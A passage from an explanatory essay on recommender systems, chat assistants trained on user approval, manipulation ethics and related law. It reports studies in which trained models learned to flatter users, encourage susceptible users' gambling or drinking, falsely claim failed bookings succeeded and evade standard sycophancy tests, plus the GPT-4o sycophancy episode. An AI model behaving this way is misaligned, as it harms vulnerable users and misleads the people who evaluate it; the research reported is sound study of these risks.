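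A simpler explanation for much of that difference is that the algorithm promoted posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted those expressing care for others or for nature. If it did so for everyone, the result would suit Republicans better than Democrats even without any effect from replies. The conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found a year earlier is consistent with this explanation. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving replies no weight for a random group of users and checking whether the mismatch shrinks.

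The study contains no measure of whether anyone's beliefs changed.

### Extreme videos on YouTube

Later research has mostly not supported the popular theory that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. In 2023, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and others reported that viewing of extremist channels was concentrated in a small group of people who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment.

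Homa Hosseinmardi and others (2024) tested YouTube's recommendations using programs that watch videos automatically. Each program first watched the same videos as a real person. Some programs then kept copying that person, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the programs that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than those that kept copying, and the difference was largest when the person copied had watched a lot of partisan content. When programs with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos.

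This is fairly strong evidence against a drift toward partisan content on YouTube, at least since the company changed its recommendations in 2019. It doesn't rule out harm to the resentful minority. They may have been looking for extremist videos, but YouTube still helps them watch more by keeping such videos one click away for subscribers. Simulated viewers also have no beliefs, so experiments with them can't measure how the videos affect the people who watch them.

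### Why a short experiment can miss a long-term effect

Guess and colleagues changed people's feeds for three months, which is 2.5% of the time that a ten-year Facebook user had spent on the platform. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. They suggested that the experiment might have been too short, that the platforms had already been around for a long time, or that people have other sources of information.

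Whether an experiment finds an effect also depends on which opinions researchers measure. Most people identify with the same party for years, and few would change their opinion of the other party because of a few weeks of posts. Opinions about recent events are less settled. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on views of the war in Ukraine and new criminal investigations but, like Guess and colleagues, found none on partisanship.

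None of these experiments measures the effect of ranking on what people write, either. To measure it, a platform would have to change the feed for a whole country or language at once and wait long enough for publishers and politicians to notice. Facebook did roughly that in 2018, but without a control group, so comparisons like the Italian one by Germano and colleagues are still useful despite their weaknesses.

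## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

Training a chat assistant on users' reactions directly changes what it writes, whereas a feed affects writing only through authors who notice which posts do well.

Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which produce text piece by piece by choosing among likely continuations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepares a model for release. It first trains the model to imitate good replies written by people or older models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

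Those signals can include a user's thumbs-up and continued use, for instance with a reward of 1 if the user sends another message. The two can favour different replies. If someone asks how to unblock a sink, a complete answer may get a thumbs-up and end the conversation, while an answer that leaves out the last step will probably get another message.

A chat assistant has more ways to earn approval than a feed because it writes its replies instead of selecting existing posts. A feed can show a user a flattering post only if someone has already written it, usually for a general audience. If an assistant can choose between two wordings at ten places in a reply, it can produce 1,024 versions. It can also use details the user has just mentioned, change its argument when the user objects, and misreport what it has done. Training it on users' approval is therefore likely to produce sycophancy,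 a tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than tell the truth or give good advice.

Developers also pay people to rate replies, but a model generally has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. When users rate replies, their own messages reveal a lot about them.

### An experiment with 2% susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to treat susceptible users differently. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. It talked with simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations, treated as thumbs-up,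 and the worst-rated sixteenth, treated as thumbs-down. They repeated this with each new version until ratings stopped rising.

They did this in four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users describe an urge, such as gambling or drinking, and want support for it. The model learned to encourage them, sometimes with practical advice.
- **Booking.** Users want a ticket, but the booking tool fails and they can't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had worked, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
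- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
- **Politics.** Users ask about a political topic in a way that reveals their opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, in conversations of only one or two turns, so they didn't require planning far ahead. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce much more harm.

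At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth more highly. The researchers divided the therapy users into two groups and gave the model notes on each user, much like an assistant's memory. The notes implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Only the susceptible users rewarded harmful validation.

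Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to those users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group got smaller.

Some invented ratings show why training leads there. Suppose susceptible users give harmful validation 9 out of 10 and honest advice 4, while everyone else gives them 2 and 8:

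| What the model does | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
| --- | --- |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.92 |
| Gives everyone harmful validation | 2.14 |
| Validates only the susceptible users | 8.02 |

Targeting gets the highest average rating, but only by a tenth of a point, so a company that tracked average approval would hardly notice the change. Such a small group has more influence when the assistant is trained on the extremes. If a developer ranks all conversations together and keeps the top sixteenth as positive examples, a group of 2% of users who give the highest ratings can supply almost a third of them.

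The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied, after training it with a user pool in which 10% were susceptible. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

Standard tests didn't detect the problem. Two measure sycophancy, for example by checking whether a model praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. A third measures how often the model completes a sentence with something toxic. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no differently from the original model. This makes sense, because the test questions contain no sign that the user is susceptible, and without such a sign the model behaves normally. The safeguards the researchers tried during training helped only partly, and some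 led to subtler manipulation.

### How much depends on the simulation

Nobody knows how many real people would reward an assistant for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a small minority would, which seems plausible. They accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails. They also cite an experiment by Wen and others with real people, in which training on human approval led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions.

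The notes on each user are a more serious weakness, because they almost told the model whom to target. The researchers checked this by replacing the hints about gullibility with other information:

| What distinguished the two groups | What the model learned |
| --- | --- |
| Fairly clear signs in the user's message | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the original notes |
| Faint signs in the user's message | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two |
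| Nothing at first, only later replies | Harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |
| Favourite colour, red or blue | Harmful behaviour toward users who liked red, also faster than before |

So the model didn't need hints that anyone was gullible. The researchers suggest that the original hints may even have slowed it down by making the safety-trained model more careful.

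But half of the users in this check were susceptible, rather than 2%, which makes susceptible users much easier to identify. With the invented ratings above, harmful validation raises the expected rating only if the chance that a user is susceptible is more than about 55%. To push the chance that high, a clue has to be only 1.2 times as common among susceptible users as among others when half of all users are susceptible, but about 59 times as common when 2% are.

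Favourite colour would still pass, because it separated the two groups perfectly, but later replies probably would not. If susceptible users made up 2% of the total and received harmful replies 75% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else, only 7% of harmful replies would go to them. Low ratings from the other users would presumably teach the model to be more cautious, and Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that an assistant trained on approval can find a very small group from a clear clue, but much weaker evidence that it can do so from faint ones.

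The researchers repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model. Harmful behaviour rose sharply in these too, so a quirk of Llama is an unlikely explanation. The replication tested whether harm emerges, but not whether each model can pick out 2% of users. All of these models are far weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026, which can infer more about a person from a conversation but have also had different safety training.

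### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has trained models on real users' approval. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

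In its longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simple sum shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. (OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

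| Weight of approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If the weight starts at 20% and two changes each add ten percentage points, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tests new versions on a small share of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they use the assistant. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. As with A/B tests of feeds, choosing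 versions this way selects for approval even when the reward doesn't include it.

The episode is fairly strong evidence that rewarding approval can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once. It is hardly evidence of targeting, because the update changed the assistant's behaviour for users in general. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. OpenAI's first statement, according to a copy on its forum, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

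### What flattery does to people's judgement

Sycophancy outlasted that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

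They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant. One version flattered users about as much as commercial models did, and the other did not. People who talked with the flattering version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, where people rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right.

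Participants trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again, even though its replies left them less willing to reconcile. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated those replies about 9% higher in quality. Training on users' approval can therefore reinforce flattery despite its harmful effect.

Personality, demographics and familiarity with AI made little difference to the effects, so flattery seems to influence people in general, not just an especially vulnerable few. But a 2% minority of 800 people would be only 16, too few to learn much about from the study. The participants also reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

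Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the main evidence on the other side. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an assistant. The assistant was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who leaned opposite ways, choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the assistant than without it. They should have been further apart if sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

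Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the opposite. The likely explanation for the result is that even a biased adviser supplies information. Someone who plans to put all their money into one share may hear three arguments for it and two against, and might not have thought of the two against on their own. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the assistant made people slightly more accurate.

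The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with one that didn't flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering assistant with no assistant. Flattering advice can be worse than honest advice and still better than no advice. A more sycophantic version of Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant brought people's choices together less, but didn't push them apart. The subject probably matters too, since most people have less pride at stake in an investment exercise than in a quarrel with a sister.

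They also found a possible limit to the incentive to flatter. People considered the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models. Approval may rise with flattery up to roughly the level of existing assistants and then fall, in which case training on average approval would stop increasing flattery at that level. But a model that can tell users apart could still flatter some of them much more.

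Research on politics is similarly mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Batista and Griffiths (2026) write in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophantic assistants made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, and led people to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in those experiments had no effect on attitudes, and that only models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

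Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with an assistant. A label saying that the assistant might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make up. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and others that found people are unlikely to notice sycophancy without a label. A series of studies reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests that sycophancy also makes talking to other people less rewarding over time.

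### Models trained to win sales, votes and likes

A company could also train a model on how an audience responds to its writing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model was then trained on the version most of them preferred. In one form of training, it also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

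The trained models usually won more often against the originals, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Harmful content mostly increased as well. These are the shares of messages that another model flagged, before and after the form of training that included the audience's thoughts:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
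| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The largest of these increases is 188.6% according to the paper's summary, but that is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,000 to 48. Llama's posts, by contrast, became more accurate as they won more approval. Some of the other pairs of figures in the summary combine results from different models or training methods. For example, a 6.3% gain in sales comes from one method, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing said to accompany it comes from the other.

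The link between winning and deceiving is also inconsistent. Qwen's sales pitches contained 57% more misrepresentation after training but won almost no extra sales, so the misrepresentation may have been a side effect that didn't help persuade anyone. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), but that doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

El and Zou trained their models on the majority's choice and gave them no information about individual readers, so the models could learn what works on an audience as a whole but not how to find its most susceptible members. In that respect, the experiment resembles the GPT-4o update more than the simulated therapy sessions.

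### Advertising and memory in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, on its free plan and its low-priced Go plan. By 31 August, they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than half a percent of Meta's rate, but the potential audience is large, since ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

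Advertisements in ChatGPT appear below replies, and advertisers have been able to bid for clicks since May 2026, when OpenAI published *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system chooses advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes" and takes advertisers' bids into account. The system uses the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation switched on, can also use past chats, memory and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. Advertisers don't see the conversations.

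This looks much like the auctions on Facebook, but with better information about each user. A feed might need many showings to detect that someone is trying to win back gambling losses, whereas a person may simply tell an assistant. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, clear clues like this made a small group easy to single out.

OpenAI has rules that should reduce the danger. It doesn't show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, or near sensitive topics, which it says include personal health, mental health and politics. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company also checks whether a conversation is suitable, to help keep advertisements away from emotionally vulnerable people. OpenAI's help page doesn't list debt or gambling among its examples of sensitive topics, though the list may not be complete. The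 checks may also miss someone in financial trouble who asks only for a cheap loan.

OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a language model that reads the conversation and nominates advertisements while a separate process writes the reply. If the two stay separate, advertising revenue doesn't directly affect the reward for the answers. It could still affect the reward indirectly through heavier use, as in an organic feed. OpenAI says in its advertising principles that it doesn't optimise for time spent, but by its own 2025 account it looked at usage, among other things, when testing new versions.

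Advertisers are also getting better at measuring influence. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is working with three measurement companies on experiments that compare different areas and can measure how many purchases an advertisement caused. If sellers use the results to decide where to advertise, they will spend more on reaching the people whom advertisements influence most, whether or not the purchases are good for them.

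In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that users who click on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. Separating advertisements from answers protects users less here, because the advertiser's message is itself a conversation. If a business trained its agent on completed sales, the agent would have the same kind of reward as El and Zou's sales models, but unlike them it could adapt its pitch to each customer's replies.

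## When serving a responsive user becomes exploitation

An agent that adapts its sales pitch to each customer could be acting like a good shop assistant or a con artist. People usually tell the two apart by the seller's intent, but a model trained on completed sales may not have any. Whether it can still wrong a customer depends partly on how we define manipulation and exploitation.

Daniel Susser and others define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Exploitation concerns instead who gains, and from what. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), treats it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argues that it can occur in a deal that leaves both sides better off. A driver stuck in a snowdrift may gladly pay $2,000 for a tow that normally costs $100. The tow company has exploited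 the driver's situation without manipulating the driver.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four considerations that definitions of manipulation depend on, though all four are open to dispute.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward through a person's behaviour, mood or beliefs. But a system may lack the data or capacity to act on an incentive, and an untrained model choosing outputs at random could, by extraordinary luck, manipulate someone without having one. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to explain much of the manipulation that systems learn, so removing them may help however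 manipulation is defined.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective, without claiming that it has a mind. Susser's definition requires intent to manipulate, while the philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator pursue some aim and be reckless about the means.

Hal Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, has proposed a test of intent modelled on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By this test, an advertising system that is rewarded for clicks and shows someone a scam intends the click, which meets all four conditions. It doesn't intend the loss of the person's savings, because it gets no data on the loss, doesn't predict it and gains no reward from it. Leaving intent out of the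 definition of manipulation also creates a problem, since a harmful item that a system showed once, as a random experiment, could then count as manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be hidden to some degree, because someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue instead that manipulation can work on people who know exactly how it works. For example, someone may be able to explain why autoplay is effective and still watch four more episodes. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of for an influence to count as hidden. Most users know that a feed is personalised, few know how, and possibly nobody knows which patterns the model has found.

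A common test for harm is whether the person would have been better off, on balance, without the action. To apply it, someone has to decide what would have happened instead, such as a different feed or no feed. Some influence also bypasses reasoning and does good. For example, making organ donation the default raises registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. A few researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation so that they don't have to judge harm, but then software that orders maths exercises to help students learn faster would count as manipulation too.

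### Five recommendations from one formula

The same ranking formula could recommend crime novels to a fan of crime novels, betting offers to someone chasing losses, grief videos to a bereaved person, diet videos to a teenager, and a second scam advertisement to someone who clicked the first. The incentive and intent are the same in each case because the system predicts a response and is rewarded if the person responds. The targeting is also almost equally hidden, except that the scam advertisement is itself a lie. Most of the moral difference must therefore come from the harm done and the reason the person responds.

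The crime fan responds because they enjoy the books. Even if the shop's model has detected that this reader can't resist a cliff-hanger, the reader gets a book they like and risks only the price of a paperback.

The gambler responds because of earlier losses. Suppose a bookmaker keeps 5% of all stakes on average. It earns $2.50 a week from a customer who stakes $50 a week. If the same customer has a bad month and starts staking $1,000 a week to win the money back, the bookmaker earns $50 a week, twenty times as much, and each further loss gives the customer more to chase. The bookmaker may be open about the offer's terms, so "exploitation" fits better here than "manipulation".

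Grief videos are harder to judge. Imagine two widowers who watch every one they see. One feels less alone hearing other people's stories, while the other can't bring himself to scroll past and feels worse each night. Their records are identical, like Alice's and Bob's, so no one can tell from clicks alone which of them the feed is serving.

A teenager's response to diet videos, even an enthusiastic one, is a weaker reason to recommend more of them, partly because of the teenager's age and partly because the two-hundredth video is harmful even if a single one may not be.

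The clearest case of exploitation is showing a second scam advertisement to someone who responded to a first. Nobody who understood the offer would want it, and the platform earns money by acting on its record of that person's earlier response.

Serving a responsive user, then, can reasonably be called exploitation when the response comes from a weakness the user wouldn't endorse, the user is worse off for it, and the company running the system profits and knows or should know this. Under the last condition, the company is responsible, so there is no need to settle what goes on inside the model. The second widower's case also stays open until someone has reason to suspect that the videos are hurting him.

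### Two systems with identical outputs

Suppose two companies advertise a fake service for recovering stolen money to the same million people. An engineer at one company instructed the system to find gullible users. Nobody at the other company did, but its system learned from clicks which users respond.

Victims lose the same amount whether a system was instructed to target gullible people or learned to do so from clicks. Some would still care about the difference, since people tend to mind being singled out as a target more than being unlucky. If gullible people stopped clicking, the system that learned from clicks would soon show them something else, while the instructed one would continue. Deleting the instruction would stop the instructed system, but if the learned pattern were erased, the other system would learn it again from new clicks.

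Carroll and colleagues discuss the work of Kenton and others, who define an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The click-trained system meets this definition for clicks but not for harm. If the victims began losing twice as much money but clicked just as often, it would keep showing the same advertisements.

The designers differ most at the start. The engineer who wrote the instruction meant to prey on people, while the designers of the click-trained system may have been careless or may have had no good reason to expect the result. They lose that excuse once they learn what the system does. If a company finds that clicking on scams brings people more scams, as Meta's documents described, and leaves the system unchanged, it has chosen to let this continue, which looks a lot like Baron's recklessness. Carroll and colleagues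 also insist that calling a system's behaviour intentional doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

A court would find the instructed system far easier to deal with, because a lawyer could present the instruction as evidence of intent. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require proof of intent, but the legal scholar Lauren Willis argues that courts still treat it as key evidence. She adds that courts often ask whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable person, which makes little sense when a system has picked one person at one moment. She also warns that a company that shows everyone something different may be unable to reconstruct what any one user saw. The role of intent can also vary by country. Manipulating a financial market is an offence in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom has no such requirement.

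### Respecting what adults choose

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may override an adult's choices only to prevent harm to others. On this view, a legal betting offer to a willing adult is a service, and withholding it for their own good is paternalism.

The objection matters in practice because a system that shields people has to guess who needs it. In the example of the harmful video and 300 million users, about 8.5 million people clicked at least twice in ten showings. If the feed hid such videos from all of them, 56% of the people it restricted wouldn't be susceptible. The company would also have to keep, in effect, a list of people it considers weak-willed. Many of them would find that insulting, and the list would be valuable to scammers. The widower who takes comfort in grief videos would lose access to them.

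Ashton and Franklin's reply starts from people's preferences about their own preferences, which they call meta-preferences. They call a taste that someone wishes they didn't have a "guilty pleasure", and one that someone is glad to have a "righteous pleasure". A gambler who wants to bet tonight but wishes they didn't want to has conflicting preferences. Designing a feed to serve only the craving shows the gambler no more respect than designing it to serve the wish. Self-exclusion schemes, which let gamblers ask betting companies to turn them away, already serve that wish. They aren't paternalistic in Mill's sense, because gamblers themselves ask to be excluded.

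People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed this taste would be helpful. They suggest that a system that could predict such effects should ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance.

Ashton and Franklin's approach has gaps, some of which they point out themselves. Someone can be embarrassed by a taste for reality television without wanting to lose it. A system could also change users' meta-preferences, meaning their wishes about what to want, and so produce the consent it relies on. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary tastes, since a nearby burger restaurant changes what people want for lunch but not whether they want to be healthy. They leave open how easily a recommender could shift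 meta-preferences.

Carroll and colleagues consider asking users directly what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. They warn that platforms have a conflict of interest about some of the answers, and that acting on others might be unethical. The diet videos are probably an example of the second problem, because a teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely wish to want food less. Asking about meta-preferences would then give the wrong result. An adult's considered wishes seem a better guide than either clicks or a company's idea of what is good for people, but someone else has to judge what is good for that teenager. Mill would have agreed, since he excluded children from his principle.

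### What European law prohibits and requires

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It took effect in February 2025, and breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

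The distortion can be either the system's "objective" or its "effect", so the two companies in the thought experiment would be in much the same position. A neighbouring ban covers deceptive and "purposefully manipulative" techniques whoever the target is, though the word "purposefully" may make intent matter again.

The law lists only three grounds of vulnerability. Age covers the teenager, and economic situation might cover a gambler deep in debt, since the law's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example. Bereavement and gullibility aren't on the list. Groups identified by a model, such as people who watch betting highlights after midnight, aren't covered either unless a regulator can connect the pattern to one of the three grounds. The preamble adds that ordinary advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation if it complies with the law.

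Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their design and algorithms, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The regulator doesn't have to identify a victim or prove that anyone meant harm, and it can act on a risk the company failed to assess, as in the TikTok proceedings. This approach suits diet and grief videos because the harm builds up over many legal posts.

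| Law | What a regulator or claimant must show | Does intent matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, exploitation ban | A listed vulnerability, distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | No, the effect is enough |
| Digital Services Act | A systemic risk that the platform failed to assess or reduce | No |
| US negligence law | Careless design or operation that was a substantial factor in someone's harm | Not for compensation, but often for punitive damages |
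| US consumer-protection law | Usually a deceptive or unfair practice | Often not required, but important as evidence |

### American verdicts and settlements

A Los Angeles jury gave the first verdict on addictive design on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said that a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in her harm.

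The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports. Meta's share equals about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. Intent mattered to half of the award because the punitive damages depended on malice or fraud, according to EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

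Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", while Google said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Meta's point is scientifically fair, but a substantial factor in a harm doesn't have to be its only cause. American courts also generally make a negligent defendant pay for the full harm to an unusually fragile victim, so showing that a sturdier child would have suffered less is little help.

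Both companies also invoked Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) explains that Kaley's lawyers focused instead on design features such as autoplay. They had good reason not to argue about which posts the feed chose for her, so the verdict is weak evidence about learned targeting. In June the trial judge denied a new trial, and in July both companies filed notices of appeal. No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December.

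A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after deciding that the company had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million and ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that he likened the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. The comparison suits a system that has no intentions, because a factory owner can be required to clean up pollution even if he didn't want to cause it. Meta said it would appeal.

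The largest case began in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Ruwitch (2026), in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, reports that four states argued that Meta knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger. The case therefore centered on what the company knew and told the public, and the states did not have to show that an algorithm intended anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Meta social media trial*, notes that the jury was only advisory, that California's lawyer put the sum at stake at $193 billion, and that the often-quoted $1.4 trillion was Meta's own figure.

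Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion while denying the allegations. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that $12 billion, about three weeks of Meta's revenue, is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta agreed to accept an independent auditor, limit teenagers' use at night and let them switch to a chronological feed, but the deal doesn't address infinite scroll.

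It also left the claims of individuals and school districts in place. More than 1,600 districts filed complaints in 2026, according to *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026). One of them, Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled in May, shortly before its trial. Boninger criticises its agreement with Google for entrenching Google's products in the district's schools and releasing the company from responsibility for future harms.

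The next Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict. Two teenagers said that addictive design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. A trial might have produced evidence of how much body-image content the platforms had shown the teenagers and whether they had looked for it.

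## Changing what the system is rewarded for

Damages and fines give a company a reason to change its feed but don't specify what to change. The company could reward the system for something other than engagement, rank posts by a different rule, limit what it shows to people at risk, or give users more control. Companies and researchers have tried all four, sometimes on millions of users.

### Asking people what they thought

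Much of what outsiders know about rewards other than engagement comes from a daylong workshop with staff from seven large platforms, described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts, for instance asking whether a post was worth the user's time.

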